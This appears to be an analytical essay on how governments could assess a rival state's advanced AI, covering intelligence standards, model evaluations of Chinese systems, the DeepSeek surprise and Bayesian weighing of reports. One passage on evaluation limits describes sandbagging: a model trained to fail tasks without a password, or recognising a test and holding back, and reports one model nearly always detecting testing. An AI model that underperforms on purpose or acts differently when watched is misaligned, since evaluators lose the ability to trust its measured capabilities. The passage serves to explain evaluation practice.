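# Judging whether a rival state has built advanced AI: intelligence, attribution, verification and the risk of misperception

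## What a government would need to find out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. No government has publicly confirmed that a rival has built it, but some American analysts want Washington to prepare for the possibility. Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, advised a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that the government should have plans ready in case China got ahead. Any government that received word of such a breakthrough would have to judge it with methods that were developed for assessing missiles, troops and nuclear plants.

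Suppose an intelligence chief tells a head of government that a rival's leading laboratory has an AI system that does the work of the laboratory's own researchers. The system chooses experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and uses the results to design its successor. The source is one person, who heard it from a colleague. The head of government asks whether it is true. Answering that requires answering five separate questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the other four open.

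### Five questions in one report

A government would need to find out whether the system exists at all. The colleague may have used a working model, watched a staged demonstration or seen a slide about next year's plans, and after two retellings all three can sound the same. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often misread Chinese AI in this way, mistaking ambitions in central policy documents for achievements. Better evidence would be an account from someone who has used the system, or output that no known model could have produced.

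A government would also need to find out what the system can do. A system that "does the work of researchers" could be one that writes most of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments, or one that runs the whole programme and hands over the results. To tell which it is, the government would need the system's results on actual tasks, or at least a witness who has set it tasks and seen where it fails.

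A government would also need to find out who controls the system, because companies rather than governments build most frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Chinese developers ranging from giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance to start-ups such as DeepSeek. A ministry might command the system, have access on request, or not know what the company has. Contracts, orders and access lists are evidence of who has control, but test scores are not.

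The rival's compute, the amount of calculation available to it, limits how many copies of the model it can run. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. The number of copies matters as much as their skill in that scenario, because a laboratory that can run only fifty has a remarkable research tool and little else. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If that is right, and both sides had the same model and equally efficient software, China could run about one copy for every 16 American ones.

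Intent may be the hardest thing to establish, because the rival's leaders may not have decided what to do with advanced AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, considers four readings of whether China is pursuing AGI at all. It concludes with a mixture of all four, in which AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Evidence about intent comes from private conversations, budgets and military orders, and it goes out of date faster than evidence about buildings.

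Some of the answers may be alarming while others are reassuring. A real system that runs in few copies, at a company that has not told the armed forces about it, calls for a different response from one that a general staff already uses against foreign networks. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it would intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and participants in such an exercise would need all five answers before they could sensibly choose a response.

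### Why AGI has no agreed threshold

The five questions deliberately leave out "is it AGI?" because the term is too loosely defined. CNAS reports the general definition as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. "Human levels" could mean those of the average adult or the best specialist, and "a wide variety" could mean all office work or only the parts that matter for research. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system may fail, how much supervision it may need or what it may cost to run.

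Two analysts could agree on every fact about a rival's laboratory and still disagree about whether it has built AGI. Its system might program as well as the top 1 per cent of programmers and design useful experiments, but lose track of any project that lasts longer than a month. One analyst calls this AGI, reasoning that the other abilities will follow from programming and research. The other says no, because a person who couldn't hold a job for more than a month would not count as generally competent. More spying won't settle this, because they differ over what "AGI" means. They could still agree completely on what the system would do to the country's cyber defences.

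It is more useful to ask whether a rival's system has reached a capability with serious consequences, such as finding and exploiting flaws in defended networks without help, than whether it counts as AGI. CNAS similarly urges the US government to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. It also warns that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, a rival will not reach AGI on any particular day, and a warning that it is "about to" will mean different things to different readers.

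### From raw report to assessment

Intelligence services collect in five main ways, and each suits some of the questions better than others. Human sources, such as an engineer at the laboratory, are often the best source on intent but also the most exposed to rumour and lies. Intercepted signals can settle who has control, for instance if a ministry writes to the laboratory to demand access. Imagery, mostly from satellites, shows construction and cooling equipment, which help indicate scale. Physical measurements, such as of heat, can show how heavily a site is being used. Open sources are everything that people publish, including papers, job advertisements, company accounts and, most usefully, models that anyone can test. Satellite images cannot show what the software inside a data centre is able to do, so judging capability depends heavily on human sources, intercepts and released models.

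These channels all deliver raw reports. "A source with indirect access said that the new system has replaced the research team" is a raw report, and it can accurately record what the source said even if the statement is false. An assessment is a judgment that analysts reach after weighing the report against the rest of their evidence. American agencies write their assessments under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The directive requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and to describe how good their sources are, including the chance of deliberate deception. They must also consider rival explanations and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their minds.

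It also fixes what words of probability mean. An analyst picks a term from the scale below, and each band has two permitted wordings.

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
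| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The probability bands attached to words such as "unlikely" are wider than everyday usage suggests. A head of government who reads that a rival is "unlikely" to have advanced AI may relax, though the word can mean a probability as high as 45 per cent.

Confidence differs from likelihood because it describes the basis for a judgment, including how much source material there is, how good it is and how well the analysts understand the subject. Two assessments can both put the chance of an event at 60 per cent, even if one rests on a single second-hand source and the other on years of consistent reporting. The next report could easily overturn the first but would barely change the second. To stop readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A compliant note on the imaginary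 laboratory might read: "The laboratory probably has a system that carries out routine research engineering. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one source without direct access." The directive does not define low, moderate or high confidence, so a careful reader gives more weight to the stated reason than to the label.

### Intelligence, attribution and verification

People who ask how a government "knows" something about a rival often confuse three activities. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the agencies' yearly public statement, contains an example of each.

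Intelligence is the attempt to learn what another state has or plans, usually without its help. For example, the agencies assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and they reached that judgment without Beijing's cooperation.

Attribution starts from an event and works back to whoever was responsible. On 11 March 2026 a hacking group linked to Iran said it had attacked an American medical technology company and erased 200,000 systems. Investigators would still need to establish whether the group did what it claimed and whether anyone in the Iranian government ordered it.

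Verification means checking a state's declaration or its compliance with a commitment, normally through procedures the state has accepted. Under the New START treaty on nuclear arms, Russia and the United States exchanged data about their forces. Russia suspended the exchanges during the war in Ukraine but, according to ODNI, kept to the treaty's central numerical limits. Without the data, anyone judging whether Russia is within those limits has to rely on intelligence.

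In a single AI crisis, a government could need intelligence, attribution and verification, and a good answer from one would not settle the others. It would need intelligence to learn whether the rival has the system, attribution to learn who stole the model it was built on, and verification to learn whether both sides are respecting a limit they later agree on.

### The public position in late 2026

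The agencies published the threat assessment on 18 March 2026. It discusses AI far more than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted, though mostly as a force that shapes other threats. ODNI describes the United States as the leader in AI innovation and China as "the most capable competitor", which aims to displace it as global leader by 2030. The year before, according to the newspaper Dawn, the agencies had written that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to do so. On the directive's scale, that means a probability of at least 95 per cent that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed.

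The AI section of the 2026 edition does not mention AGI or estimate the size of the American lead. Readers can infer little from these omissions, because the document is unclassified, covers mainly the year ahead, and has a foreword offering policymakers more information in a classified setting.

The public has to rely on people who test models to learn the size of the lead, and their estimates in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to about nine months. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, though the developer's own figures implied about two. (The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)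 The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. The most recent estimate is from the end of November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

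By other measures, the gap looks trivial. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared it "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

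Part of the conflict is a matter of units. The October figure compares a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model with 83.4 for Anthropic's on the LiveBench test. If top scores rise slowly because little room remains above them, 2.3 points can take many months to gain, so the same two models can be both 3 per cent and half a year apart. Gaps in months are also hard to measure because companies release models at intervals, and there is rarely an American model with exactly the Chinese model's score to count from. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three options: use the next American model above, use the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The first two shift the estimate in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the curves.

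The measured lag also depends on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat the leading American models at one kind of coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI assessed its hacking ability the same month, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the frontier. For general capability, a lag of six to nine months seems the best reading of the evidence, mainly because the estimates that pool many tests agree with one another, while the dramatic ones tend to rest on a single leaderboard.

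CAISI's eight-month gap compares only publicly released models, so even a perfectly accurate figure would miss anything either side has kept private. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, which gives outsiders an unusually good view, but they could stop. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the trained parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company whose system could do the work of AI researchers would have a stronger reason to withhold it, because the system would be most valuable to a laboratory that kept it to itself.

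The public gap can overstate or understate the real one. If a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model five months ahead of its public one, while American companies released everything at once, a public gap of eight months would hide a real gap of three. If the Americans were the ones holding back, the real gap would be thirteen months. Qian found people in Washington unable to say how large a lead would be enough, and attributes this to anxiety, including the fear that China has some "secret advantage" that benchmarks miss. The public record doesn't support that fear, but it can't rule it out, because tests of released models show only where unreleased work started. A laboratory whose last public model trailed by eight months would have had to close that whole gap with models it hadn't released.

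## Testing the claim: what an AI system can do

The imaginary source reported that the rival's system does the work of the laboratory's researchers. Nobody can test that claim as it stands. A claim about capability becomes testable when it includes the task, the system's success rate, the cost per attempt, the amount of human help, and the number of attempts that can run at once.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The testers gave K3 a foothold in the network, and nobody was defending it. The attack takes 32 steps, and they estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The launch price was roughly $12 per million tokens, according to Axios' *China's open-weight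 Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), so an attempt would cost a customer at most about $1,200.

Even this careful claim is imprecise. The test produced one success in ten attempts, a sample so small that the true rate could be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The test also provides little evidence about scale, and the best evidence on that came from Moonshot's customers. Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers within two days because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

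The head of government would need the same details about the rival's laboratory. A system that finds a better training method in three attempts out of ten, and that an engineer restarts every day, is a valuable assistant. If 500 copies of it ran unattended and succeeded nine times out of ten, they could change how fast the laboratory's research advances.

### What each kind of access can establish

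An assessor is best placed when it has the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. Developers of "open-weight" models publish them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers they controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions, swap in another model or filter the answers. Testers with the weights can also repeat a test as often as they like, or retrain the model to see what else it can do. They can establish that this model performs a given task at a given rate and cost, but not that the developer has no better model.

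A public interface, such as a website or a paid connection for programmers, allows many of the same tests, but the developer still controls what happens between the question and the answer. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited K3, cautioned that some of its results on refusals and knowledge partly measured the provider's behaviour. Testers may also have only limited access. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and could run three sets of tests on it, including a search for flaws in real software.

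An interface can even mislead an assessor about whose model is answering. The Japanese company Sakana AI claims "frontier capability" for its product Fugu Ultra. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the product switches between publicly available models, drawing on American laboratories' work. Someone who tested only its answers might conclude that Japan had built a frontier model of its own.

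A staged demonstration is weaker evidence because the developer chooses the task and which attempt to show. The audience may be seeing the best of a hundred runs, or answers typed by a hidden person. The demonstration is much stronger evidence if the visitor brings the problem, especially one whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. Even then, the visitor learns that the system can succeed, but not how often it does.

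Published scores cover more tasks, but the developer usually chooses which ones to publish. scaling01 counted 35 tests in Moonshot's own results for K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. If a developer releases the weights, others can rerun the tests and could expose invented scores. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's science results this way. If the model is secret, outsiders can't rerun the tests and have to rely on the developer's word.

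Hearsay is the weakest evidence. A government can use it to decide where to look, but there is no system to test, so any checking has to start with the source. Hearsay can also begin as conjecture. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible" that the Chinese privately had very good models. He presented this as a guess, and it was a reasonable one, but someone who repeats it may leave out the "quite possible".

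### Why full access does not settle it

Assessors who can run any test they like may still disagree, because a score depends on the set-up as well as the model. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The likely reasons are differences in the instructions, the software tools around the model and the amount of text allowed per attempt. Anzen Research tested K3 in two configurations, and the results on misbehaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between them.

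Two such scores can both be valid but measure different things. Giving every model the same set-up is the fairer way to compare developers. A government that wants to know what a rival's laboratory can do should care more about the model's score with the laboratory's own best tools, since the laboratory will use them. An outside assessor may not have those tools, even if it has the model's weights.

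The choice of test can matter as much as the set-up. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, based on standard coding tests. CAISI ran the published weights on its own programming test and found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

One possible explanation is contamination. If a test's questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorised answers to questions it could not otherwise solve. CAISI therefore keeps some of its tests private. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, it measured GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent, against 79 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42 and 60. Contamination could explain the wider gap on the private test, but the gap could also be wider because PortBench is harder and so spreads the models' scores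 further apart. The comparison gives reason to distrust the public score, but it does not prove that Z.ai trained on the answers.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, leads testers to underestimate a model. Elicitation means using instructions, software tools and enough computing time to get a model to perform at its best. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were still 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. On harder tasks that take many steps, a developer that has spent months building tools for its model could have a much bigger advantage over an outsider using generic tools.

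A model might also underperform on purpose. Its developer could train it to fail certain tasks unless the user supplies a password, or the model could recognise a test and hold back. Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised that it was under test. Testers therefore can't assume that K3 behaved as it would in ordinary use, though the finding doesn't show that it held back. Testers who have a model's weights may be able to bring out a hidden ability by retraining the model on a few worked examples.

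All this makes success much more informative than failure. If a model completes a task and nobody finds contamination, it can do the task. If it fails, the assessor learns only that this team, with these tools and this budget, did not get it to succeed.

### DeepSeek and the surprise of January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, after investors concluded that a small Chinese company could match the best American models for a few million dollars. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief about what the intelligence agencies had missed, reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

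Its author thinks the signs were there. Chinese media had been profiling DeepSeek since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its large new office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards the cost of computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company's abilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

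Most of these signs look better in hindsight than they would have at the time. Plenty of Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders, new offices and a helpful city government, and most of them produced nothing like R1. DeepSeek's own public releases were far better evidence. In November 2024 it had opened a preview of its reasoning model to the public. The V3 technical report, which included the cost figure that later alarmed investors, had been free to read for a month before the crash. Someone who understood the report and had a reader in government could have given a warning in early January without any secret source.

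The cost figure came from simple multiplication. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The report listed a cluster of 2,048 chips. The main phase of training used 2.664 million chip-hours, which would have taken 54 days on that cluster, so the figures are at least consistent. Outsiders could also check them against the model's published size and the amount of data it was trained on.

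DeepSeek said plainly that its $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the price of buying the chips, the value of other companies' work, and the further training that produced R1, a step the company later said cost $294,000. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek acknowledging that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though the company denied including them deliberately. The figure was probably honest for what it covered, but comparing it with the entire budget of an American laboratory was a mistake.

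Much of the argument then moved to how many chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood it to have about 50,000 H100s, a chip that Washington had barred from sale to China. He offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but as a mixture of H100s and two weaker versions, the H800 and H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules. It published more detail than Wang, though outsiders couldn't check its sources. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

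These claims are less contradictory than they sound. A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, and DeepSeek had not claimed that its 2,048-chip cluster was everything it owned. The number of chips helps to show how much research DeepSeek could do and how many users it could serve, while the type helps to show whether it had got round export controls. SemiAnalysis's estimate is the most useful because it breaks the total down by type, but it is still one firm's estimate.

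Trend data had predicted something like V3, though not who would make it. Epoch AI had estimated in early 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, as training methods improved. It put the training of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. V3 came out 21 months later, so the trend implies that matching GPT-4 should by then have taken about a sixth as much:

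2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2^(21/8) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴

V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The estimate came this close partly by luck, because Epoch's range for the halving time, five to 14 months, would put the answer anywhere between about 1 and 7 × 10²⁴. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably did somewhat better than the central trend. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. He placed V3 near the level of American models seven to ten months older, and roughly on the existing curve of falling costs. As a competitor, he had reasons to play V3 down, but the calculation supports his conclusion.

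If the result was near the trend, the surprise needs another explanation. The Cipher Brief article blames the agencies' priorities, which still directed most collection and analysis to traditional security threats, and bureaucratic rules that made it hard for analysts to talk to American companies. Officials may also have assumed that export controls guaranteed Chinese developers would stay far behind. The author's inference that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research is harder to accept, because officials who say they were surprised may have received a warning and not read it, and the classified record is not public.

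### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The US government has responded publicly to such surprises by testing the models itself. CAISI published five assessments between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Findings published | Models | Main result on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model ahead on almost every test |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release; modest gain over V3.1 |
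| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI; hacking only) | Significantly below the frontier, above GLM-5.2 |

For its 2025 assessment of DeepSeek, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks covering performance, security and censorship. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1, and there was hardly any gap in general knowledge. In the comparison CAISI published with its Kimi K2 results, V3.1 scored 89.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8, so an analyst who had seen only that test would have reported parity. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40 and GPT-5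 73.5.

By the time it tested V4 Pro, CAISI was combining its results into a single scale, with a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI converts V4 Pro's score into a lag in months by comparing it with the trend in American models over time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

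That result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and came within five points on two more. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning) and a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek had not reported scores on any of those three. CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results, which answers the charge that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. But outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI inferred V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

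A single scale also hides differences between a model's abilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model released six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one released only four months earlier. A government worried about its networks should use the four-month figure. Readers should also check CAISI's summaries against its test results. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but its table shows K2 scoring nearly 14 points higher on one of the two hacking tests and about seven points higher on both mathematics tests.

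It is fair to suspect CAISI's evaluations of political bias, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the first one as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". But its results have not always favoured American models. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five tests out of seven, which is a reason to trust its test results more than political speeches about them.

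### Whether warning had improved by 2026

On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They named no country, company or model. Most of the statement is advice to company boards, such as to patch software faster and replace old systems.

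Readers took different predictions from the agencies' warning. CyberScoop understood it to mean that the hacking abilities of models such as Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year. Officials told Axios that the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, and Axios reported that both countries had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. If that is right, the agencies were also admitting that earlier forecasts had been too slow. They gave no probability and described no event that would prove them wrong, so their prediction is difficult to score.

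Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 24 days after the warning. That day Axios cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early results might overstate its reliability. The next day Axios ran its headline about America's erased lead. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*. He also accused Chinese firms of distillation, which Moonshot denied.

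Others thought the alarm was excessive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026), the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek in 2025. OODA Loop summarised an opinion article arguing that K3 was good but below the frontier, and probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

The government tests on 23 July largely supported the sceptics on hacking. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed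 that attack once, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. That is a real danger in a model that anyone can download, though it is well short of what CyberScoop had understood the agencies to predict.

These results cover only hacking, and K3's position on the overall hacking scale is based on ExploitBench, so it has a wide margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on that benchmark in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean very little, but the gap between K3 and the leaders is far too large to be explained by this variation.

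Private forecasters had not done especially well. A week before the release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recalled when K3 appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 did not strictly refute either forecast, since early assessments put it level with Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5, but it came close enough to surprise many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to Brookings.

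Governments became faster at evaluating models after release. CAISI published its findings on R1 more than eight months after the model came out, partly because the White House had ordered such evaluations only in July 2025. CAISI took 36 days to report on Kimi K2 Thinking and 22 days to report on GLM-5.2. It reported on K3 with UK AISI in seven days, although that assessment was much narrower. A false impression of DeepSeek's costs and abilities had months to take hold in 2025 before the government published any tests, whereas in 2026 officials had a partial correction within a week of K3's release.

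There is much less evidence that warnings before a release have improved. The Five Eyes statement was early and roughly right, but it was too general for anyone to conclude from it that a start-up with about 300 employees would come near the frontier in July. Agencies may have given more precise warnings in secret. CAISI's faster work would not provide earlier warning, because its testers could start only after a company had made its model available.

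## How far one report should change an estimate

Until a rival's laboratory lets outsiders use its system, a foreign government must rely on reports, many of which will be mistaken or irrelevant. The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), where she examined why Japan's attack in December 1941 came as a surprise. American officials had decoded Japanese cables and followed ship movements, evidence that Wohlstetter called "signals". But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, officials could not distinguish the signals from "noise", the mass of conflicting or erroneous information that reached them in the same weeks.

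Some of the intelligence did point to Pearl Harbor. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made officials less watchful. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. An officer reading the reports in November, before the attack, couldn't pick out the important ones as easily as we can now.

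Wohlstetter's terms describe the difficulty without showing how much a particular report should count. For that, analysts can use Bayes' rule.

### The arithmetic of a single report

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

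Take the imaginary source who heard from a colleague that an AI system does the work of the laboratory's researchers. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose analysts had put the chance of such a system at 2 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 49. They think there would be a 30 per cent chance of receiving a report like this if the system existed, and a 3 per cent chance if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is ten:

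1/49 × 10 = 10/49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17 per cent

If 1,000 governments were in the same position, the rival would have the system in 20 cases, and six of those governments would receive the report. In the other 980 cases the rival would not have it, but about 29 governments would receive the report anyway. The claim would therefore be true for only six of the 35 governments that received the report, or about 17%. People often expect a much higher figure because the report is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

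If a second, independent report of equal strength arrives, the odds rise tenfold again, to 100 to 49, a probability of about 67 per cent. On the American agencies' scale of probability terms, the first report moves the claim from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", and the second moves it to "likely".

But suppose the second report comes from an allied service whose agent spoke to the same colleague. Given the first report, the second is equally likely whether or not the system exists, so its likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at 17 per cent. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, where a single claim arrives through several channels and appears to have been confirmed. It could easily happen with AI, where an engineer's boast can reach a newspaper, an investor and two embassies within a week.

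Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Two engineers who attended the same demonstration can confirm that it took place, but a trick could have fooled them both. If the second engineer's account, given the first, is only twice as likely when the system is real as when it is not, the probability that it is real rises to 29 per cent rather than 67. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who updates on signals that may be independent or correlated while deciding whether to raise the alarm or wait to learn more.

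### What went wrong over Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no such stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

In 2005, the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, contains enough detail to show where the mistakes would enter a Bayesian calculation.

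The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so they had good reason to begin with suspicion, and the commission did not blame them for it. One mistake was to let that suspicion grow until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. Nuclear analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. This means their prior was close to certainty. Someone who starts out 99 per cent sure that a programme exists, and then receives evidence ten times likelier if there is none, will still be 91 per cent sure. The planners of 1941 had the opposite problem, because they thought a Japanese attack so unlikely that ordinary warnings could hardly change their estimate.

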